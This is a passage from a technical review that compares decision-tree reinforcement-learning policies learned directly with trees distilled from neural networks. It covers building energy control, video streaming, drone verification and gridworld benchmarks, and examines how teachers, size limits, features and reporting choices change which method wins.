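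| Controller | Extra cost, euros per m² | Extra discomfort, degree-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Directly learned tree | 0.033 | 0.42 |
| Predictive control | 0.037 | 2.91 |
| Simulator's standard rules | 0.208 | 6.05 |
| Neural reinforcement learning | 0.266 | 24.41 |

Predictive control plans ahead with a model of the house and, in this experiment, perfect forecasts. The averages for predictive control and neural learning include several versions of each, some of them poor, so comparing averages favours the tree. But under all six conditions the tree also beat the neural controller that had the same features and actions. It used a very simple rule that keeps the room at about 21.2°C, just above the lower comfort limit for occupied hours.

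Ruddick and colleagues also used six trees to control a small simulated electricity grid. With its rarely used branches removed, the best set of trees chooses among only 12 settings. The trees averaged a discounted penalty of 19.2, where lower is better, compared with 14.4 for predictive control with perfect forecasts. A neural method averaged 35.6, or 16.2 without its four worst runs. Excluding those runs is reasonable because the tree method also discards its worse runs.

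*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) distilled a DQN into trees with 3, 7, 15 or 31 tests for the same simulated house. The researchers trained soft tests one at a time, always splitting the leaf that differed most from the DQN, and then converted them to hard tests. Over 14 test days, the larger of these uneven trees came closer to the DQN's reward than full trees with the same number of tests.

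The two studies don't show which approach is better for this house, because they used different features, power levels and weights for cost and comfort. Van Puyvelde and colleagues also didn't compare their trees with the standard rules. Neural controllers did worse than those rules in the 2023 results, so their teacher may have done worse too.

### Batteries and the rules already in use

Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, tested TreeC on real equipment. They reproduced the electrical systems of four houses with real solar panels and batteries, and used adjustable heaters to imitate the appliances and a car charger. Each house had one tree for the battery and one for the charger. The researchers searched for these trees in five training runs, each simulating a million candidates, using data from January to March.

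The standard rules store spare solar power, use it when the house needs electricity, and charge the car immediately at full power. Between April and June 2024, each controller ran each house for 12 days. A separate safety program corrected commands that would overload the grid connection, but sometimes not by enough.

| Controller | Electricity cost, euros | Energy above the grid limit, watt-hours |
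|---|---|---|
| Directly learned trees | 171.7 | 27.1 |
| Standard rules | 171.7 | 408.4 |
| Predictive control | 172.8 | 295.5 |
| Neural reinforcement learning, still training | 216.1 | 593.9 |

The trees saved no money compared with the standard rules, but they overloaded the connection far less because they usually charged the car more slowly. A planner with perfect forecasts would have reduced the cost to about 138 euros.

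The trees were small enough for the researchers to find out what had gone wrong. In the first house, both trees could be written with three tests. The battery charged when electricity was near its cheapest price of the day and otherwise followed the standard rule. The car charged fast when the battery was nearly full, and otherwise at low or medium power depending on the time. In the third house, the tree charged the battery from midnight until 15:00. That may have suited the winter training data, but in spring it meant buying electricity when solar power could have filled the battery. In a simulation, restoring the standard battery rule in that house saved 10.5 euros, enough to put the trees ahead.

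Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, used distillation for a similar task. They trained an A2C network on data from a campus office building with solar panels and a battery, then trained a tree with at most five levels to imitate it. On the test data, the network earned 568 euros more than the existing controller, but the tree earned only 29 euros more. A tree fitted to the existing controller's actions earned 1,420 euros less than that controller.

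The tree's limited choice of actions may explain more of these losses than its depth limit does. The tree can only charge, discharge or do nothing, whereas the network can choose any current between −60 and 60 amperes. The tree's lead of 29 euros is uncertain. Butt and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, but when they retrained the network without humidity data, its gain fell from 568 euros to 32.5. Humidity should matter little to a battery, so much of that drop may be chance. They conclude that the tree can't replace the network but could replace the existing controller if the operator wants a transparent system.

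### Video streaming and data-centre traffic

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a version of VIPER to distil two slow networks. One, Pensieve, chooses one of six video qualities for every four seconds of a stream, using features such as the recent download speed, the amount of video already loaded and the previous quality. Loading this network made a web page take about ten seconds longer to open. The other, AuTO, schedules data transfers in a data centre, but it takes so long to decide that it can handle only long transfers individually.

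The distilled trees performed within 2% of both networks and made decisions 27 times faster. Pruning the Pensieve tree from up to 1,000 leaves to 200 lowered its performance by less than 0.6%. The smaller tree is easier to read and store but hardly any faster.

Even 200 leaves are too many to take in at once, so Meng and colleagues printed only the top four levels. The tree's first split is on the previous video quality. They then connected that feature directly to the output of the Pensieve network, and the retrained network scored 5.1% higher on a measure of viewing quality. The top levels were enough to guide this improvement to the network, but not to predict what the tree would do in every case.

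Here too, the established alternatives are hand-written rules. Earlier work found that both networks performed significantly better than such rules. A tree that performs at most 2% worse than its network should also beat them, unless the network's lead was smaller than that.

### A heating controller checked leaf by leaf

In *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, An, Ding and Du (2024) distilled trees with no depth limit for a simulated five-zone building in two American cities. The trees set the thermostat based on the indoor temperature, four weather measurements and the number of people present.

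The teacher was a planner that, at each step, tried 1,000 random plans in a learned model of the building and began the one that looked best. Because the plans were random, it could choose very different temperatures in identical conditions. The researchers therefore ran it repeatedly for each recorded state and fitted the tree to its most frequent choice. The table gives results for one simulated January, with savings relative to the building's standard rules.

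| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the tree | 1,199 | 3,291 |
| Leaves corrected after checking | 0 | 88 |
| Energy saved by the tree, kWh | 149.6 | 71.8 |
| Energy saved by the best earlier planner, kWh | 129.6 | 32.5 |

The trees beat the standard rules in both cities. An and colleagues report that the trees also saved 68.4% more energy than the earlier planner. That figure is the average of the gains in the two cities, about 15% in Pittsburgh and 121% in Tucson. In total across both cities, the trees saved 37% more energy than the planner.

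A program checked whether every leaf for rooms that are too cold sets the thermostat above the current temperature, and whether every leaf for rooms that are too warm sets it below. In Tucson, 88 leaves failed the test for cold rooms, and the researchers changed their settings to the middle of the comfort range. This guarantees that the controller pushes the temperature in the right direction, but not that the room becomes comfortable. For rooms that are already comfortable, the researchers could only estimate that the temperature stays in range about 95% of the time.

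Good control didn't require trees this large. Performance stopped improving at about 100 training records, and a tree fitted to 100 records has at most 100 leaves. With more data the trees kept growing, to about 600 leaves in Pittsburgh and 1,646 in Tucson. The extra leaves made little practical difference for a controller that only a computer has to check and run. A tree took 0.19 milliseconds to make a decision, compared with 326 for the earlier planner.

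### Drones that exchange messages

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) uses a tree as a stand-in for a neural network that is too complicated to check, not as a controller. Five simulated drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, send each other one of 128 possible messages and try to reach three targets within 200 steps. The networks, trained with a multi-agent version of PPO, succeed in 73.8% of episodes.

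CART fitted one tree per drone to 100,000 recorded actions. At depth 15, each tree has about 1,800 tests and matches the network on 97.9% of new records, averaged over five seeds. Fifty hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range, raised agreement from the 78.2% reached with the drones' raw observations. Increasing the depth to 20 raises the number of tests to about 4,200 and checking time by 71%, but agreement only to 98.3%.

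Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a probability model and used a program called PRISM to check it against 18 requirements, which took 52 minutes. The model met 16 of them, including all five safety requirements. For example, its collision probability was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. The original networks collided in 0.2% of 10,000 simulated episodes.

These results are estimates, not proofs about the networks. The model covers two drones at a time, represents the others by statistics from earlier flights, and adds up the risks of all ten pairs. The researchers put the worst-case error from those statistics at 0.08 percentage points per pair. For the 21 pairs among seven drones, that is 1.68 points. They write that the total risk would still be well below 1%, but the worst-case error alone is larger than that.

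The disagreement between tree and network is a bigger obstacle. They disagree on 2.1% of steps, so the worst-case bound on the networks' collision risk is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless, as DAgger's guarantee was on FrozenLake. To guarantee a risk below 1% this way, the tree would have to agree with the network on more than 99.996% of steps. Adding 2,400 tests raises agreement by only 0.4 percentage points, which is far too little. Flying the drones with the trees themselves would remove this problem, but not the errors in the statistics.

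The task-completion results are harder to trust. The trees have a 43.8% chance of reaching all targets in time according to the model, and the networks do so in 48.2% of simulations, far below their stated success rate of 73.8%. The trees also meet a requirement to reach at least three targets, which is all of them, in 70% of episodes.

Farooq and Iqbal suggest that people inspect branches of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to leaves where collisions are likely, since they don't expect anyone to read all 1,800 tests. Each branch contains less than 1% of the tree, so a reader can check how a drone behaves in one kind of dangerous situation but has to rely on the program for the rest.

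## How environments, teachers and size limits change the winner

Vos and Verwer compared direct learning with VIPER on 13 small problems in 2023, and returned to the same problems with different methods and settings in 2024. In the first study, their exact solver OMDT beat VIPER on eight problems. In the second, DTPO, which needs only a simulator, beat VIPER on just three of those eight (XOR, the tiger problem and the tree network). VIPER won on tic-tac-toe in the first study but lost to DTPO in the second. Of the ten problems with a winner in 2023, six had the opposite winner in 2024.

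Some of these switches in winner are small. On the smallest FrozenLake, VIPER led by only 0.74 to 0.73 in 2024. But the largest FrozenLake had a clear winner in both studies. OMDT won by 0.68 to 0.19 in the first, and VIPER won by 0.62 to 0.15 in the second. The direct method, VIPER's teacher, the size limit and the scoring all changed between the studies. Counting wins can't show which of these changes caused a switch, but on some problems we can rule out all but one.

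### Size limits: VIPER on XOR

VIPER had a normalised return of 0.34 on XOR in 2023 and scored 996.65 out of 1,000 in 2024. The two results can be compared by converting each to the share of actions that are correct. The agent earns 1 for a correct action and loses 1 for a mistake, so random play averages zero, and a normalised return of R means that a share (1 + R)/2 of the actions are correct. Discounting does not change this, because every action leads to a random state. The last column below assumes that the later versions kept these rewards.

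| Study | Size limit | Teacher | Runs | VIPER's score | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vos and Verwer, 2023 | Depth 3 | Exact | Mean of 3 | 0.34 | 67% |
| Vos and Verwer, 2023 | Depth 4 | Exact | Mean of 3 | 0.90 | 95% |
| Vos and Verwer, 2024 | 16 leaves | DQN | Mean of 3 | 996.65 of 1,000 | 99.8% |
| Vos's dissertation, 2025 | Depth 4 | Perfect score | Best of 3 | 509 of 1,000 | 75% |

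The teacher can't explain the improvement in 2024, since no DQN can be better than an exact solution, so the remaining explanation is the size limit. A tree of depth 4 can also have 16 leaves, so the shape that the limit allows matters as well as the number of leaves.

On XOR, no first split helps much, so CART may begin by cutting a thin slice off one edge, where chance produces a small gain. Suppose it cuts k such slices before it splits at the middle, and each slice takes two leaves. The rest of the square then needs a perfect tree of two levels and four leaves, so the whole tree has k + 2 levels and 2k + 4 leaves. A depth limit of 3 allows one wasted slice, a depth limit of 4 allows two, and a limit of 16 leaves allows six.

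The apparent advantage of direct learning on XOR also depends on the size limit. At depth 3, OMDT beat VIPER by 1.00 to 0.34. With 16 leaves, DTPO won by 1,000 to 996.65, a gap no larger than its standard error.

VIPER's results on the largest FrozenLake are harder to explain. Its tree reached the goal in 11% of runs in 2023, and its trees averaged 62% in 2024. More leaves alone do not explain the improvement, because VIPER's normalised return in 2023 was 0.19 at both depth 3 and depth 4. The leaf limit may have helped by allowing deeper branches. The DQN may also have been easier to copy than the optimal policy, although it reached the goal less often (64% against 92%). Testing whether the teacher mattered would require running VIPER with both teachers under the same leaf limit.

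### Teachers: VIPER on 3D navigation

VIPER scored a perfect 1.00 on 3D navigation in 2023, when it copied an exact solution, but 0.00 in 2024, when it copied a DQN that also scored 0.

Two other changes should have helped VIPER. The size limit rose from 8 leaves to 16, and Vos and Verwer cut the robot's chance of disappearing in each cell to a fifth of its original value. If the goal is in the opposite corner of the cube, the shortest route takes 12 moves. A route chosen without regard to the risks would succeed about once in 4,000 attempts at the original average risk of 50% per cell, and about 28% of the time at 10%. The task became much easier to learn, and DTPO found good trees with the same 16 leaves. The failed teacher is therefore the only plausible reason for VIPER's drop, which turned a tie between direct learning and distillation into a complete win for direct learning.

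In the SYMPOL study, Marton and colleagues found mixed results on the control tasks with PPO, but SYMPOL won on all five when they replaced PPO with A2C. SYMPOL was also trained with A2C, and without the growing gradient batches that normally stabilise it, but the distilled trees still lost more return on every task.

### Scoring: VIPER on cart-pole

VIPER's published results on cart-pole range from a perfect score to 73% of the maximum. All are undiscounted.

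| Study | Step limit | Teacher | Tree limit | Runs | VIPER's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, 2018 | 200 | Policy-gradient network, 200 | One test (smallest tree) | One result | 200 |
| Topin and colleagues, 2021 | 200 | DQN or exact policy | Depth 2 | 50 | 200 |
| Kohler and colleagues, 2026 | 200 | DQN | Depth 2 | 20 | About 185, best 200 |
| Vos and Verwer, 2024 | 500 | DQN, 306 | 16 leaves | 3 | 367 |
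| Marton and colleagues, 2024 | 500 | PPO, 500 | Depth 5 | 5 | 457 |
| Marton and colleagues, 2024 | 500 | PPO, 500 | Depth 8 | 5 | 480 |

Marton and colleagues attribute the perfect score from 2018 to the version of the task used, which had a 200-step limit and, they write, less randomness. In the standard software, however, both versions use the same physics and the same range of starting positions, so the difference that matters is the step limit.

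A simple model shows how much. Suppose a tree has the same chance p of dropping the pole at every step. Its average return with a limit of N steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p.

With p = 0.0008, this gives 185 out of 200, the score of a typical distilled tree in 2026. With a limit of 500, the same policy would score 412, which is between the results of Vos and Verwer and those of Marton and colleagues. Its share of the maximum would fall from 92% to 82%. Real trees may lose more, because a slow drift causes failures late in the episode.

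The average of 367 also reflects a weak teacher. The DQNs averaged 306, so VIPER's trees did better than the networks they copied. The 367 is the mean of only three runs, with a standard error of 121, so it could, for example, come from two trees that lasted about 488 steps and one that lasted about 125. Marton and colleagues cite the 367 as evidence that their own VIPER results are in line with other work, but their teachers always scored 500, so the comparison is little help in judging whether they ran VIPER well.

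Tree size explains less of the difference. Raising the depth limit from 5 to 8 allowed eight times as many leaves but added only 23 points. Costa's evolved trees balanced the pole for all 500 steps with two tests, so VIPER's trees were large enough to get a perfect score.

Even with the longer limit, cart-pole scores are too close to rank the better methods. SYMPOL averaged 500, DTPO 494, and Costa's evolutionary search 500.0 with a distilled tree in the starting population and 499.9 without one. The same search failed on lunar lander without the distilled tree, so testing only on cart-pole would miss the teacher's value. Cart-pole can still reveal a method that fails outright, as iterative bounding did there in 2026.

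### Environments: what a theorem about mazes covers

Some environments have good trees that are also shallow. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) proves this for one kind of maze. The agent's position consists of d whole numbers, and each move changes one of them by 1. The maze has k obstacles, each a box with sides parallel to the axes. A move always succeeds unless the agent walks into an obstacle, in which case it stays where it is. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every move until it reaches the goal.

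The theorem states that a tree of depth O(log k + 2^d) can represent an optimal policy. This means that the depth is at most a constant times log k + 2^d. In two or three dimensions, 2^d is only 4 or 8, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the number of obstacles. The proof builds the tree:

1. Extend the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze, and draw lines through the goal too. Call the points where they cross corners.
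2. Each region between neighbouring lines is either completely free or completely blocked, so the agent can move anywhere inside a free region without hitting anything.
3. Rearrange a shortest route, at no extra cost, so that it leaves every region through a corner.
4. Calculate the shortest distance from each corner to the goal.
5. Build a tree whose first tests find the agent's region by repeatedly halving the list of lines. The remaining tests compare the region's corners by the distance to the corner plus the distance from there to the goal.

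The last tests are oblique because these distances are sums of several coordinates. An axis-aligned tree might need extra tests to approximate each oblique test in steps.

Ten obstacles in two dimensions give at most 21 lines in each direction, so each coordinate has at most 43 possible positions, on one of the 21 lines or in one of 22 gaps. Six yes-or-no tests per coordinate find its position, and three more choose among four corners, for a depth of 15. But the two coordinates have 43 × 43 = 1,849 combinations, so the tree may have more than a thousand leaves. Doubling the obstacles adds only two levels but almost quadruples the number of combinations.

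Mansour and colleagues measure interpretability by depth, and conclude that it requires no loss of performance in mazes. Each decision in their tree is easy to follow, but the whole tree could still be too large to read, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a good tree with 8 or 16 leaves.

Many gridworld benchmarks also break the theorem's assumptions. Mansour and colleagues extend the theorem to mazes where every action has the same chance of leaving the agent in place, which slows the agent down but doesn't change the best route. They leave other kinds of noise as an open problem. On FrozenLake, the agent slips sideways, which can make a short route past a hole worse than a long detour. In 3D navigation, the risk varies from cell to cell, and in MiniGrid's DoorKey, the agent also turns and carries a key.

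Iterative bounding usually failed on the four-cell grid, even though the grid fits the assumptions. A shallow tree is known to exist for such a maze, so when learning fails without a tight limit on leaves, the cause is the learning method or the kinds of test it allows. On FrozenLake, a low score may instead mean that no tree of the permitted size is good enough.

### Features: relative positions and absolute coordinates

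The choice of features can matter more than the choice of method. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) trained PPO networks with 15 seeds on an eight-by-eight version of DoorKey and distilled each network into five policies. Four were trees, made with either plain CART or VIPER, using either absolute coordinates or features that describe objects relative to the agent. The fifth was a list of rules in the logic programming language Prolog. Garrido-Merchán trained all five only on the eight-by-eight grid, then tested them on other sizes.

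The table gives interquartile means, which average the middle half of the seeds. The size column gives medians for the trees and the rule list.

| Policy | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART, relative features | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 17 leaves |
| VIPER, relative features | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 leaves |
| CART, absolute coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 | 359 leaves |
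| VIPER, absolute coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 leaves |
| Prolog rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 rules |
| PPO network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 12,038 parameters |

A test such as "the agent's column is at least 5" refers to a different part of the room when the grid changes size, but a test of whether the agent faces the key means the same thing on any grid. The coordinate trees fell well short even on the grid they learned from, although Garrido-Merchán describes them in the introduction as matching there.

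Changing the features raised VIPER's return on the original grid by 0.46 and shrank its tree to about one twenty-eighth the size. Changing the method has much less effect once the features suit the task. In the SYMPOL study, which gave trees the contents of the cells around the agent, SYMPOL and all four sets of distilled trees scored between 0.958 and 0.963 on DoorKey. Readers could learn almost nothing about two methods from a comparison in which one used coordinates and the other used relative features.

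However, reported sizes can leave out computation done by relative features. One of the Prolog predicates searches for the shortest path to an object and returns the next move. The nine rules are short partly because this search handles the navigation, and the size column doesn't include it. Garrido-Merchán writes that the relative trees use the same features as the rules, so they may also have benefited from the search.

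The number of features also affects how large an axis-aligned policy must be. Suppose a slanted boundary separates two actions, and the policy may choose the wrong action in a fraction ε of states. Garrido-Merchán shows that the policy must distinguish on the order of (1/ε)^(d−1) cells, where d is the number of features. For an error of 5%, that is about 20 cells with two features, 8,000 with four and 1.3 billion with eight, up to a constant factor. A tree needs far fewer leaves if the boundary depends on only two features, because it can ignore the others.

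This may partly explain why small axis-aligned trees do well on cart-pole, which has four features, and often do badly on lunar lander, which has eight. But Costa's axis-aligned tree solved lunar lander with 18 tests, so a policy can earn a high return without following the teacher's boundary closely.

### Reporting: means, best runs and budgets

Reporting the best of several runs instead of the mean can change the winner. Suppose method A averages 400 with a standard deviation of 20, and method B averages 380 with a standard deviation of 60. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of six runs will average about 425 for A and 456 for B, so B wins despite its lower mean.

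In the 2026 cart-pole experiment, trees learned directly with DQN scored on average 132 points lower than a typical distilled tree, but the best scored only 25 points lower. On cart-pole swing-up, the ranking of DTPO and VIPER also reversed between a comparison of their means over three runs and one of their best results from six, though the batch size changed too.

An interquartile mean over 15 seeds leaves out almost four runs at each end, so a method that failed completely in three runs could still look perfect.

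Researchers also tune the competing methods unequally. Marton and colleagues ran 60 trials per task to choose settings for SYMPOL and for the neural network. They then distilled the best network into trees at two fixed depths, and they describe no similar search over how to fit those trees. SYMPOL's lead may therefore partly reflect the extra tuning. In 2026, Kohler and colleagues instead tuned direct learning more, trying up to 48 combinations of settings for it while using default settings for CART. Their result is more convincing because direct learning still lost.

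Training budgets are just as hard to equalise. DTPO and VIPER each used about 15 million steps, including the training of VIPER's teacher. That comparison is fair for someone starting without a trained network, but an engineer who already has a good one needs only VIPER's extraction stage, which took about 4.7 million steps, or simple distillation, for which Marton and colleagues used 25 recorded episodes.

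A budget can also suit one direct method and not another. SYMPOL trained for 1 million steps, which would give DTPO only 100 updates at its usual batch size. Neither study compares SYMPOL with DTPO, so it is unclear which would do better with the same number of steps. OMDT's main constraint is computing time, since its lead over VIPER depended on having two hours instead of five minutes.

Authors tend to test their methods where they expect them to work. In 2023, Vos and Verwer included XOR, which they noted is notoriously hard for greedy tree algorithms such as the one VIPER uses. For DTPO, they chose tasks with informative features and left out games played from pixels. Topin and colleagues designed a road with potholes to show what iterative bounding could do. Garrido-Merchán changed the size of the grid, a test that policies relying on absolute coordinates could hardly pass.

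Such tasks help explain why a method works, but they are less useful for estimating how often it will win. Published comparisons also tend to favour the kind of method their authors propose. Bastani and colleagues introduced VIPER and found that it beat a direct alternative, while results in the studies that introduced OMDT and SYMPOL favoured direct learning. The DTPO study is an exception, since its authors reported a lower average return for DTPO than for VIPER on ten of 17 problems.

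The table lists the main comparisons between direct learning and distillation. Where a study reported several sizes or teachers, the winner shown is for the ones listed.

| Study | Tasks | Size limit | Teacher | Seeds | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topin and colleagues, 2021 | Cart-pole, 200 steps | Depth 2 | DQN or exact policy | 50 | Almost even, with most trees at the cap |
| Topin and colleagues, 2021 | Making an item from its prerequisites | Depth compared at equal return | Exact solution | 50 | Direct, with shallower trees |
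| Vos and Verwer, 2023 | 13 small problems with full models | Depth 3 | Exact solution | 3 | Direct on 8, distillation on 2, 3 ties |
| Paleja and colleagues, 2023 | Two control and four driving tasks | 16 to 32 leaves with fixed actions | Soft actor-critic network | 5 | About even |
| Vos and Verwer, 2024 | 13 small problems and four control tasks | 16 leaves | DQN | 3 | Distillation on 10, direct on 7; direct on 4 of the 6 clear differences |
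| Marton and colleagues, 2024 | Five control tasks | Depth 7 direct, depth 8 distilled | PPO network | 5 | Direct on 3, distillation narrowly on 2 |
| Marton and colleagues, 2024 | Five control tasks | Depth 7 direct, depth 8 distilled | A2C network | 5 | Direct on all 5 |
| Marton and colleagues, 2024 | Five MiniGrid tasks | Depth 7 direct, depth 8 distilled | PPO network | 5 | Direct clearly on 2, 3 close |
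| Costa, 2025 | Cart-pole, mountain car, lunar lander, maize | Penalty for each node | Neural network | 50, or 30 for maize | Evolution from a distilled tree on 3, even on cart-pole |
| Kohler and colleagues, 2026 | Four-cell grid | One test for distilled trees | Q-learning table | 100 | Distillation, most reliably with random tie-breaking |
| Kohler and colleagues, 2026 | Cart-pole, 200 steps | Depth 2 | DQN or PPO network | 20 | Distillation |
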